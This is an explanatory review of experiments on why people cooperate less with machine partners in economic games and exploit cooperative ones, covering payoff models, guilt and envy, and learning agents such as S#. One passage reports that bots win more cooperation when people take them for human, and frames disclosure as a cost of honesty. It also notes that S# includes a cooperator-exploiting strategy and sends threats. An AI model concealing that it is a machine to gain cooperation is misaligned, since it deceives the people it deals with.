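# Why people cooperate less with machines and exploit cooperative ones in economic games

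## The games, and how values are inferred from choices

Economic games are short experiments in which two or more people make choices that together determine how much money each takes home. In many of these games, people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with one they know is human. They often expect the machine to cooperate as readily as a person would, take advantage of it, and report little guilt afterwards.

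A machine partner is any computer program in the other player's role, from a fixed rule to a language model. The machine penalty is the drop in cooperation when people play with such a partner. Part of it is algorithm exploitation, which means defecting against a cooperative machine more often than against an equally cooperative human. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Algorithm exploitation* and found it among online workers in the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran two of the same games in Japan and did not find it there.

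### The games and their payoffs

In a social dilemma, each party can gain by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate than if none does. Cooperating means choosing what serves the joint result, and defecting means choosing what serves only oneself. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Karpus and colleagues illustrate with traffic. A broken-down truck narrows a road, and two cars approach the gap from opposite directions. If both drivers slow down, they pass each other safely. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through at speed and save some time. If both push through, both have to stop, and they lose more time than if both had slowed down.

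In the 2021 experiments, the players never met, and each chose between two symbols on a screen. Each point was worth two cents. The table shows the points in three of the games, with the player's own points first and the partner's second.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 70, 70 | 70, 70 | 100, 100 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0, 100 | 20, 100 | 0, 50 |
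| Player defects, partner cooperates | 100, 0 | 100, 20 | 50, 0 |
| Both defect | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares only about their own points will defect. Defecting earns 100 points instead of 70 if the other player cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But two players who reason this way get 30 each, when they could have had 70 each by cooperating.

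In Chicken, mutual defection leaves both players with nothing, so a selfish player should do the opposite of what the partner does, defecting against a cooperator (for 100 instead of 70) and cooperating with a defector (for 20 instead of 0). With these payoffs, defecting earns more on average if the partner is more than 40 percent likely to cooperate, and cooperating earns more if the chance is lower.

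In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by matching the partner's choice. Defecting always earns 50, while cooperating earns 100 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise. A selfish player therefore cooperates when the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. The game is a social dilemma only in a loose sense, because players have reason to defect only if they doubt the partner, and they gain nothing by defecting against a cooperator.

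In the Trust game, the players move in turn. Player one can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to player two. Player two then chooses between 70 points each and a split of 100 for player two and nothing for player one. A selfish player two takes the 100, so a player one who expects this stops. But even a selfish player one should hand over the decision if they think the chance of player two choosing the even split is greater than three in seven, because their expected payoff is then more than 30 points.

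Karpus and colleagues also designed a fifth game, Reciprocity, which adds a third move. Player one can stop or go on, and then player two can stop or go on. If both go on, player one chooses between two stars each and four stars for player one with none for player two. Each star is worth fifty cents. Player two cannot earn more by going on than by stopping, so going on is a kindness to player one, who knows this when making the last choice.

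In other experiments, people divide or pool money. In the dictator game, one player receives the money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. With four players and a doubled pot, each dollar put in returns two dollars to the group but only fifty cents to the player who contributed it.

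Selfish players would give nothing in the dictator game, accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game (and so offer each other the bare minimum), and contribute nothing in the public goods game. People mostly do not behave this way. *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers by Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), reports that people give about 30 percent of the sum on average in the dictator game, offer about 40 percent in the ultimatum game, and contribute roughly 40 percent in the public goods game. Responders almost always reject ultimatum offers below 10 percent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 47 percent of players cooperate on average, but the rate ranges from 5 to 97 percent across studies. Because rates vary so widely, a cooperation rate against a machine means little unless it is compared with the rate against humans under the same payoffs and instructions.

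Economists explain the generosity by social preferences, meaning the weight a person gives to another party's payoff, or to fairness, alongside their own payoff. Suppose a player values each of the partner's points at some fraction *w* of one of their own. For player two in the Trust game, cooperating is then worth 70 + 70*w* and defecting is worth 100, so the player cooperates once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs has the same threshold, whatever the partner does. A player with a *w* of one half would therefore cooperate in both games, and one with a *w* of one third would defect in both. Real motives are more complicated than a single weight, and Thielmann and colleagues also list a wish for equal outcomes, a wish to finish ahead of the other player, and spite.

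### Played once, by strangers, for money

In a one-shot game, two strangers play once. In a repeated game, the same partners play several rounds, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. This gives even a selfish person a reason to cooperate, which makes social preferences harder to measure. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, explain that experimenters use one-shot games to remove the effects of reputation, so that any remaining cooperation must come from something else. *The Method of Experimental Economics* (2005) makes this a rule of internal validity, because researchers cannot test a theory about one-shot games on players who meet repeatedly. Anonymity also prevents reputations from forming, since players cannot reward or snub each other outside the laboratory without knowing whom they played.

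The removal is not complete. Most dealings in ordinary life repeat, and Levitt and List suspect that people bring those habits into the lab. Diners, for example, tip in restaurants they will never visit again. A review they cite covers 15 studies that compared fixed partners with partners who changed every round. Six found more cooperation among fixed partners, five found more among changing ones, and four found no difference. Players are also usually anonymous to one another but not to the experimenter. In one dictator experiment with ten dollars, 22 of 48 people gave at least three dollars under the usual conditions, but only 12 of 77 did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Other experiments cast doubt on that result.

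The effect of being watched partly cancels out when human and machine partners are compared, because the experimenter is watching in both conditions. It probably doesn't cancel out completely, because being seen to cheat a person is more embarrassing than being seen to cheat a program.

Anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, as Thielmann and colleagues point out, but looking generous in a game played for real money means giving up income. The sums are often small. Participants in the 2021 experiments received fifty cents for taking part and up to two dollars more from the game, and taking advantage of a cooperative partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma was worth sixty cents. It is unclear whether larger stakes would change behaviour. In dictator games that Levitt and List review, raising the sum from 10 to 100 dollars cut the median offer from 40 to 20 percent, but raising it from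 10 to 40 dollars made no perceptible difference.

In Levitt and List's model, a person weighs the gain in wealth against a moral cost that grows with the harm an action does to others. Defecting against a human takes income from that person, but a program has no use for money, so defecting against it may take income from nobody unless a person or an institution collects its earnings. Two conditions with identical payoff tables can therefore still be different situations to the people playing.

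### Two readings of a low cooperation rate

People might cooperate less with a machine than with a human in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they expect the machine to defect and don't want to end up with nothing. Or they might expect it to cooperate, and defect to get the 100 points. Mistrust and exploitation lead to the same choice, but good evidence that the machine always cooperates should remove mistrust and could make exploitation worse.

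The direct way to tell them apart is to ask participants what they expect their partner to do. Karpus and colleagues did this in eight of their nine experiments, recording each participant's predicted cooperation separately from the participant's own choice. They did not pay for accurate predictions, because a player who cooperates could then bet on the partner defecting, as insurance against going home with nothing, and the prediction would reflect a hedge instead of a belief. But without payment, participants lose no money by distorting their predictions, and someone who plans to defect may find it comfortable to say that the partner would have done so too. The researchers argue that they asked about humans and machines in the same way, so a difference between the two sets of predictions should reflect the partner.

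The Trust game separates mistrust from exploitation without relying on what players say about their motives. Player two chooses after player one has already cooperated, so player two faces no risk and only decides whether to cooperate for 70 points or defect for 100. Player one risks being exploited but cannot exploit player two. Lower cooperation with machines would therefore suggest mistrust if it appeared among people in the first role, and exploitation if it appeared among those in the second. The 2021 experiments found it only in the second role.

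In Chicken, a player who expects the other to defect should cooperate, because doing so saves 20 points. Greater mistrust of machines should therefore raise cooperation with them, so mistrust can't easily explain lower cooperation in this game. The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply like to beat machines. A player who defects against a partner who is about to cooperate gives up 50 points but finishes ahead, 50 to 0. If rivalry were the main motive, people should cooperate less with machines in this game too.

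Thielmann and colleagues also describe a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exit. Either player can withdraw, and both then receive a fixed amount between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Players who defect in the ordinary game out of fear will take the exit, while those who defect out of greed have no reason to.

### From choices to values

Researchers use all of these designs to infer what people care about from what they do. Some AI researchers want to build systems that infer what people want or value from evidence such as their choices, which is called value learning. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the program learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward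 function under which it makes sense. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a household robot that watches someone walk to the kitchen every morning, grind coffee beans and wait by the machine. The behaviour makes sense if the person wants coffee, so the robot infers that they do. It should then use what it has learned to help, for instance by having a cup ready, rather than come to want coffee itself.

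Inferring values from choices requires assuming that people act, at least approximately, to get what they want. Even then, there is rarely a single answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The person in the kitchen might want caffeine, warmth, or ten quiet minutes before the children wake up. More observations narrow the possibilities, especially when those motives would lead to different choices.

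A system that learns a person's goal, and doesn't just copy their movements, can apply what it learned in new settings. A robot that had memorised the steps across one kitchen would be lost in another, but the knowledge that its owner wants coffee would still apply. This assumes that the values people's choices reveal in one setting also guide their choices in another. The assumption is safe for coffee and kitchens, but whether it holds for dealings between people and machines is the point at issue. A system that repeatedly watched player two share the points with human partners could reasonably conclude that people give a partner's payoff a weight above 3/7. If people give a machine's payoff less weight than that, the system will wrongly expect them to share with machines as well.

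The assumption calls for caution even when everyone involved is human. Thielmann and colleagues note that people's behaviour in one economic game is far from a perfect guide to their behaviour in another, including when the games offer the same opportunities. Levitt and List describe a sharper case from List's work with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, though no rule obliged them to. List then sent buyers to approach dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know anyone was recording them. When a buyer had no way to get a card graded, or was unlikely to come back, dealers offered hardly any extra quality for a higher price.

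Levitt and List offer two interpretations of results like these. People may have no general trait of social preference, or they may have one but think only some situations call for it. If the trait does not exist, a machine that learns from behaviour cannot learn anything stable from past choices about how people treat others. It can still learn a good deal if people have the trait and apply it selectively, provided the record of their choices includes who or what the other player was.

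## Computer opponents and bots, 1994 to 2019

In the earliest of these experiments, in the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and several colleagues took known findings about how people treat one another and tested whether they still held when a computer replaced one of the people. Two of their papers, from 1994 and 2000, made the phrase "computers are social actors" well known. People were polite to computers and returned their favours. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people did this while recognising that they were dealing with machines. The results were different once researchers put computers into games played for money.

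### Manners and money

Reeves and Nass (1996) explain the politeness test with a phone call. If a writer calls a reader to ask how they liked the writer's book, the reader will probably say it was fine, but may be less kind if somebody else asks. In the computer version, people were kinder about a computer they had just worked with when that computer itself asked for their opinion.

In Hot Air's *No mercy for robots?* (2013), Nass describes his test of reciprocity, which also required some effort from participants. They worked with a computer that was either helpful or unhelpful, then did a dull colour-matching task. They did far more matching for a computer that had helped them than for another computer in the room. When the first computer had been unhelpful, they did more for the other one.

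Other experiments found that people also apply their prejudices to computers. Participants judged a computer with a female voice more competent on "love and relationships" than one with a male voice, and they trusted a computer with a virtual face of their own race more than one with a face of another race. Reeves and Nass concluded from findings like these that people automatically apply the rules of social life to media.

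The reciprocity test, however, compares one computer with another. It shows that people apply the norm to machines, but not whether they apply it as strongly as they would to a person. Testing that would require a human partner in the same role.

In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues had people play the ultimatum game with offers from human proposers and from a computer. People rejected fewer of the unfair offers when they came from the computer. Unfair offers from humans also produced a stronger response in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with negative emotions, according to de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*.

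A responder who turns down two dollars out of ten loses two dollars and deprives the proposer of eight. This makes sense as a way to punish a greedy person, but much less sense against a program, which has no intentions and no use for the money. Mistrust plays no part in the decision, because the responder has already seen the offer. People's weaker social response to the computer therefore led them to punish it less, though such a response can also make people less generous.

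Brain scans from other games fit the idea that people think less about what is going on inside a computer partner. Studies that de Melo and Terada reviewed found activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region linked to working out what others believe and intend, when people played rock-paper-scissors against a human but not against a machine. Researchers found similar patterns in the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. But participants knew that the rock-paper-scissors machine followed a fixed rule, so it had no intentions to work out. The result may reflect that particular opponent as much as machines in general.

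There is some evidence that a partner's apparent mind also affects how much money people offer it. In *The Importance of Cognition and Affect for Artificially Intelligent Decision Makers*, De Melo reports an ultimatum experiment that varied what participants believed about a computer agent. Participants offered more to agents that seemed to act on intentions than to agents that seemed to decide at random, and more to agents that expressed emotion than to agents that did not.

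De Melo and Terada combine the two lines of research by taking the evidence from the games to suggest that people can treat machines socially but place them in an out-group by default, whereas people who applied social rules to machines without reservation could count a machine as a member of their own group. On this view, people can be polite to computers and still be stingy towards them, just as they are often courteous to strangers they would not lend money to.

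### Guilt and envy

*Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, reports four experiments. In the first, a dictator game, people gave more money to a human than to a computer. The givers had nothing to fear from either recipient, so mistrust cannot explain the difference. It is unclear whether this counts as exploitation, because the computer had done nothing for the giver, and a person may reasonably wonder what it would do with the money.

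De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), in *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, offered an emotional explanation, that people feel guilty about exploiting a person but not a machine. De Melo and Gratch (2015) had reported in a conference paper, *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, that people still feel envy when a machine comes out ahead of them, so the missing feeling is specifically guilt. De Melo and Terada, summing up research of this period, list the ultimatum, dictator and public goods games among those in which participants favoured humans over computers.

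A standard model in economics shows why it matters which of the two feelings is missing. It gives a player's satisfaction as

own payoff − *a* × (how far the player is behind) − *b* × (how far the player is ahead).

The weight *a* stands for envy and *b* for something like guilt. For player two in the Trust game, taking all 100 points is worth 100 − 100*b*, against 70 for sharing, so player two shares only if *b* is above 0.3. In a ten-dollar dictator game, each dollar given away narrows the giver's lead by two dollars, so the giver shares only if *b* is above 0.5. If *b* falls to zero when the partner is a machine and *a* stays the same, a person who shares with humans will take everything from a machine, but will still resent a machine that takes everything from them.

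This account has difficulty explaining behavior in the ultimatum game. Accepting two dollars out of ten leaves a responder six dollars behind, so the offer is worth 2 − 6*a* and the responder should refuse it if *a* is above one third. If people envy machines as much as they envy humans, they should refuse low offers from both equally often, but Sanfey's participants did not. Perhaps they envied the computer less in that setting. Or perhaps people refuse unfair human offers mostly out of anger at the person who made them, which fits the brain response better. The model cannot account for anger at someone's intentions because it includes only the final amounts.

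Questionnaires may also exaggerate the difference in guilt between cheating a person and cheating a program, because cheating a person is more embarrassing to admit. However, later work by Karpus and colleagues also found that people felt guilty after exploiting humans but not after exploiting machines.

### What the reviews made of it

Economists had meanwhile been using computer players to study strategic behaviour in general, because the experimenter controls exactly what a programmed opponent does. These studies contain a great deal of evidence about how people treat machines, much of it collected by researchers who were not especially interested in machines.

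March (2021) reviewed this literature in *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*. The working-paper version, *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, covers 90 experimental studies and concludes that people act more selfishly and more rationally when computer players are present, and that they can often exploit these players.

"More rationally" here refers at least partly to the economist's sense of rationality, in which players maximize their own payoffs. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, more selfish and more rational behaviour look the same, but in other games they can differ. For example, a player who accepts a low ultimatum offer from a computer is acting rationally in this sense but is hardly taking advantage of the computer. A program that follows a fixed rule is also easier to exploit, since a person who has worked out the rule can plan around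 it. Some of what March's review describes may therefore be skill at beating a predictable opponent, with no change in how much people care about the other side.

Chugunova and Sele (2022), in *We and It*, reviewed 138 experimental studies from several disciplines. The studies covered automated agents in private and professional settings, not only opponents in games. According to the review, researchers often took little notice of one another's work, and their findings looked inconsistent. An earlier version, Chugunova and Sele (2020), covered more than 110 studies and found that people behave more rationally with automated agents than with humans, and respond less emotionally and socially. People's willingness to accept an automated decision depends partly on the kind of task.

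The two reviews report effects in the same direction, and together they cover far more evidence than any single experiment. Their findings are also compatible with the "computers are social actors" results, since people can respond socially to computers even if they respond more weakly than they do to humans.

### A program that learned to cooperate

Most computer players in economics experiments followed simple rules. A group of computer scientists and social scientists, including Jacob Crandall and Iyad Rahwan, wanted to know whether a program could do better and win people's cooperation over many rounds.

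Repeated games are difficult for learning programs because many arrangements are possible and the partner may be learning too. In a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma, many learning algorithms were still playing more or less at random after a hundred rounds, which is longer than a human participant would want to play. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across 144 two-player games, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Algorithms related to tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move, did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not across the full set of games. Only one algorithm, S++, ranked first or second on all six performance measures at every match length.

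Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, had already tested S++ with people. Their 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, played four games of 50 to 57 rounds each and earned between 5 and 15 dollars depending on their points. They did not know whether each partner was a human or a program. Against humans, S++ earned about as much as humans did.

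That result was less impressive than it sounds, because the humans often failed to reach compromises that would have paid both sides more. In the user study of S++ that Crandall and colleagues report, human-program pairs cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. People paired with people did not cooperate consistently either. The researchers suspected that both kinds of pair needed a way to talk, so they added messages to S++ and called the result S# (pronounced "S sharp").

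S# begins with the payoff table, before anyone has made a move. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets nothing. The program looks for joint plans that maximise

*ω* × own payoff + (1 − *ω*) × partner's payoff

for different values of *ω* between 0 and 1. With *ω* at 0.5 the best plan is mutual cooperation, at 0.9 it is 5 points for the program and none for the partner, and at 0.1 it is the reverse. Alternating between two of these plans gives further compromises, such as an average of 4 points for one player and 1.5 for the other. The program keeps five plans, some fair and some lopsided.

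Each plan becomes two strategies. One follows the plan whatever the partner does. The other enforces it. If the partner departs from the plan, the program holds down the partner's payoffs until the partner has lost more than it gained by departing, then returns to the original offer. There are three more strategies, including one that maximizes the payoff it can guarantee itself and one that learns the most profitable reply to whatever the partner has been doing. When paired with a partner that always cooperates, that last strategy soon defects every time. The program's design therefore includes the option of exploiting a cooperator.

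To choose among these 13 strategies, S# keeps a running target called the aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round it treats as achievable. It sets aside every strategy whose best expected payoff falls below the target. If the partner has proposed a plan, it also sets aside the strategies that do not fit the proposal, unless that would leave none. From the remainder it picks one by a rule that looks for a good enough strategy rather than the best, and follows it for a fixed number of rounds, *m*. Then it updates the target:

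new target = *λ*^*m* × old target + (1 − *λ*^*m*) × average payoff over the last *m* rounds,

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the target moves.

In a made-up example, the target starts at 4 and *λ*^*m* is 0.9. Only lopsided plans can meet a target of 4, so the program begins by demanding the larger share. If the partner refuses and both sides get 1 point a round, the target drops to 3.7, then 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97. At that point mutual cooperation, worth 3 points, becomes acceptable. Two copies of S++ followed a similar course in simulations of Chicken. They first tried to get the better of each other, then settled on fair play when that failed.

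At the start of each round, both players could choose messages from a preset list of 19, by Crandall and colleagues' count, and neither saw the other's choice before sending their own. Economists call this cheap talk because messages cost nothing and bind nobody. S# chooses its messages according to the strategy it is following at the time. Under an enforcing strategy, it first proposes its plan and threatens to punish any departure. If the partner complies, it sends praise. If the partner departs from the plan, it complains, announces the punishment, expresses pleasure while the punishment lasts, and finally says that it forgives the partner.

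To limit the risk of communicating, S# gives less weight to proposals from a partner who keeps breaking them. Otherwise, a player could promise to cooperate and then defect every round. S# also stops sending messages to a partner who repeatedly ignores the proposals S# makes.

Crandall and colleagues tested the design in three studies with 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game called the Alternator Game against each other and against S#. The researchers counted a round as mutual cooperation when both players followed the bargain that maximises the product of their gains, where a player's gain is what they earn above the amount they could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player can guarantee 1 point, so mutual cooperation scores (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. Taking turns exploiting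 each other earns each player an average of 2.5 points, which scores (2.5 − 1) × (2.5 − 1) = 2.25.

Without messages, neither human pairs nor mixed pairs cooperated often. With messages, the rate of mutual cooperation doubled in both. Participants rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clarity of intention and usefulness of messages, and they judged S# to be human about as often as they judged actual humans to be. These results held even though S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

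Pairs of two S# copies did better than either. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two human habits. Many people broke off established cooperation, which nearly always lost them points, and a sizable share did not do what they had said they would. S# rarely did either, because its messages described the plan it was about to carry out. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if everyone had kept their word and maintained cooperation once it was established.

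So people took advantage of partners who might well have been human, and any machine penalty has to be measured against that baseline. Much of S#'s success with people also depended on its ability to talk. The follow-up study *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot communicate verbally, although it does much better with machines like itself. S# used only preset phrases, which were far more limited than the free conversation in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, where language models that played fairly later matched human partners.

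### The same partner under two labels

The interface in these studies hid who the partner was. That was a sensible way to test the algorithm, but it left open whether people would cooperate with S# if they knew it was a program. A program might play better than a human when its identity is hidden and still do worse when people know it is a program.

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated the two effects by having participants play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or a bot. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite, which gave four conditions.

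| | Participant hears "human" | Participant hears "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | True | False |
| Partner is a bot | False | True (disclosure) |

Comparing the two rows within a column shows the effect of how the partner plays, because the label is the same. Comparing the two columns within a row shows the effect of the label, because the partner is the same kind of player. An ordinary study that compares openly human with openly machine partners has only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so it can't separate the two effects. In such a study, a bot could play much better than a human and still appear no different if its label cancelled out the advantage.

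As Yasseri and colleagues summarise the result, the bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only while people took them for human. Once participants learned that they were playing with bots, they responded differently to the same kind of play.

A bot can win more cooperation by hiding that it is a machine, and both sides may earn more as a result, but this deceives the person. Designers who disclose that the bot is a machine therefore give up some of the joint benefit to be honest.

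The payoffs determine how large that loss is and who bears it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2021 experiments, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 30 points, the partner loses 70, and their combined total falls by 40. If the bot is acting for another person, that person bears the loss caused by the bot's honesty. In a repeated game, the defector may also lose points once the bot stops cooperating.

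The trade-off was found with a particular kind of bot in a particular game, and it need not hold for others. Disclosure reduces cooperation only if people react to the label as these participants did, and other research from the same year suggests that quite small cues can change that reaction.

De Melo and Terada varied the label while keeping the partner's strategy the same for everyone. They recruited 945 people in the United States and Japan for 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with points that counted towards a 30-dollar lottery. Participants believed they were playing either another person or an autonomous machine, but all of them played against a script that defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. The partner had a virtual face typical of either the United States or Japan.

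The face also showed emotions in one of three patterns. A "cooperative" face smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant. A "competitive" face showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploiting the participant. A neutral face did not react.

When the face came from the other culture, participants cooperated in 41 percent of rounds with a supposed human and 34 percent with a supposed machine. This gap appeared with neutral and competitive faces, but there was no significant difference with cooperative ones. There was also no significant difference when the face came from the participant's own culture, whatever emotion it showed.

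A face alone may therefore be enough to close the gap, but the evidence is not very strong. The overall difference of seven points only just reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.042). De Melo and Terada also tested same-culture and other-culture pairs separately in the main analysis, but finding a significant gap in only one group does not prove that the two gaps differ. They note that, oddly, when faces were neutral, people tended to cooperate more with humans from the other culture than with humans from their own, perhaps because they were trying not to appear prejudiced. Part of the apparent penalty for foreign-looking machines could therefore come from extra cooperation with foreign-looking people.

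American and Japanese participants did not differ significantly in any of this. That seems to conflict with the later finding, from one-shot games, that people in Japan do not exploit machines more than they exploit humans. The difference in format may matter, since the script in the 2019 study defected in the round after every defection by a participant, so nobody could exploit it for long.

### Unwilling to trust, or free to take

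Either mistrust or exploitation could explain the results from the repeated games. Ishowo-Oloko's design cleanly isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

De Melo and Terada's evidence from facial expressions favours mistrust, if it favours any explanation. A partner that looks pleased after mutual cooperation gives some evidence that it will keep cooperating, which should mainly reassure people who are worried about being exploited. But a look of regret might also make a machine seem more like somebody who can be wronged, in which case it would affect the participant's conscience rather than their expectation of what the machine will do.

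The dictator game results and the work on guilt suggest that people exploit machines rather than distrust them. Givers in the dictator game run no risk, yet they still gave computers less. This doesn't show that the same motive was at work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the partner can do harm and a cautious person has good reason to defect. In 2019, a designer who wanted people to cooperate with an honest bot could not have known whether to make it look more trustworthy or harder to exploit.

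## The 2021 experiments that separated mistrust from exploitation

Karpus and colleagues designed nine experiments to find out whether people cooperate less with machines because they mistrust them or because they are willing to exploit them. Each of the 1,975 participants played one game, once, and knew whether their partner was a human or a machine.

The 2021 experiments treated mistrust and exploitation as rival hypotheses. Mistrust was plausible because earlier research had found that people mistrust forecasting algorithms even after seeing the algorithms make better forecasts than they did. Exploitation was plausible because mild punishments, such as guilt or an angry look from another driver, help keep people cooperating with one another, and a self-driving car cannot give angry looks.

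In any group of players, the cooperation rate equals

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the share of players who expect the partner to cooperate, *c* is the cooperation rate among those players, and *d* is the rate among players who expect the partner to defect. Mistrust lowers *p*, and exploitation lowers *c*. With the predictions, Karpus and colleagues could measure each one separately, and they allowed for the possibility that both would fall.

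### How a session worked

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers admitted only US users with a record of good work. After reading the rules, each person had to calculate what both players would earn in two made-up outcomes, and those who failed twice had to leave without pay. Nearly half of the 5,618 people who logged in failed the tests. Another 17 percent gave up or never found a human partner.

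In the machine condition, participants read that the other player was "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". Most also read that the software was still in development and would be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The researchers first recorded how often people in a given role cooperated with each other, then had the program cooperate at random with that probability. They considered the description truthful because the program's choices followed the human pattern. They also added a delay of two or ten seconds to imitate the wait for a partner.

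In the first eight experiments, participants chose a move, predicted their partner's move, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 50 percent (a guess) to 100 percent (certain). Half predicted before choosing and half afterwards, except that player two in the Trust game always predicted first. The order made no difference to how much participants cooperated. When the result appeared, they rated from 0 to 6 how strongly they felt guilt and five other emotions, and could explain their choice in their own words.

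### Choices and predictions side by side

The table shows the results of the first four experiments. The last two columns cover only participants who expected their partner to cooperate.

| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with a machine | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected a machine to cooperate | Expected cooperation from a human and cooperated | Expected cooperation from a machine and cooperated |
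|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, player one | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% | 91% | 86% |
| Trust, player two | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% | 80% | 35% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% | 71% | 54% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% | 73% | 57% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% | 98% | 91% |

The largest difference is in the second role of the Trust game. After a human had trusted them with the decision, 55 of 73 participants (75%) shared the points equally, compared with 26 of 77 (34%) after a machine had done the same. Yet these participants had expected the machine to cooperate at least as often as the human, and they knew it had already cooperated when they made their choice.

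In the first role, people trusted machines as readily as humans. More people handed over the decision than expected their partner to share. This makes sense because handing over can have the higher expected payoff even when the partner is slightly more likely to defect than not. The yes-or-no prediction is therefore a coarse measure, and the confidence ratings help make it more precise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants did not know what their partner had chosen, so both mistrust and exploitation could reduce cooperation. Of those paired with a human, 59 percent expected cooperation, compared with 52 percent of those paired with a machine. Among participants who expected cooperation, 71 percent cooperated with a human and 54 percent with a machine. Among those who expected defection, the rates were nearly the same, at 7 of 41 with a human and 8 of 49 with a machine. The exploitation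 hypothesis predicts this pattern, because people who expect their partner to defect see no cooperation to exploit.

The formula gives a rough idea of how much each motive contributed. If only expectations had changed, cooperation would have fallen from 49 percent to about 45 percent. It fell to 36 percent, so roughly nine points of the thirteen-point drop come from people who expected cooperation but were less willing to return it.

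The difference in expectations was not statistically significant, but that does not prove people trusted the two partners equally. With about 100 participants in each condition, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 21 points less expected cooperation from machines to 6 points more, so the Prisoner's Dilemma result alone is compatible with a fair amount of mistrust. The Trust game is much stronger evidence, because player two's choice carried no risk.

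The results in Chicken are also evidence against mistrust as the explanation. Participants expected slightly more cooperation from machines than from humans, though again the difference was not significant, yet they cooperated less with machines. They were also no surer of their predictions about machines, and greater certainty would have given a selfish player more reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where doubt about the partner would have encouraged defection, confidence did not differ significantly between human and machine partners either.

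Only a minority of participants exploited their partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when the partner was a machine. Of the 101 people who faced a machine, 24 expected it to cooperate but defected themselves, compared with 17 of the 100 who faced a human. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also reports both predictions and choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for partners labelled human or AI. Under both labels, nearly half of the participants expected cooperation and cooperated, about a quarter expected defection and defected, and fewer expected cooperation but defected. The 2021 paper's claim that people are "keen to exploit" machines fits the Prisoner's Dilemma less well than the Trust game, where two thirds of participants took all the points from a machine.

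### A wish to beat the machine

People might also exploit machines because they enjoy beating them. The Stag Hunt tests this, since a player can finish ahead of a cooperator only by giving up 50 points, worth a dollar.

In that game, 90 of 105 participants cooperated with a human and 80 of 100 with a machine, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' expectations of humans and machines were almost identical. People treated machines much like humans when they could no longer gain by exploiting their partner.

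The Stag Hunt does not rule out every kind of rivalry. Suppose a player values each point of lead over the partner at *v* points of their own. Against a cooperator in the Stag Hunt, defecting is worth 50 + 50*v* and cooperating is worth 100, so the player defects only if *v* is above 1. Few people would care that much about winning an anonymous game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator brings 30 extra points as well as a lead of 100, so a much weaker wish to win could be enough to make the player defect. Karpus and colleagues conclude only that rivalry cannot be the main reason for the results in the other games.

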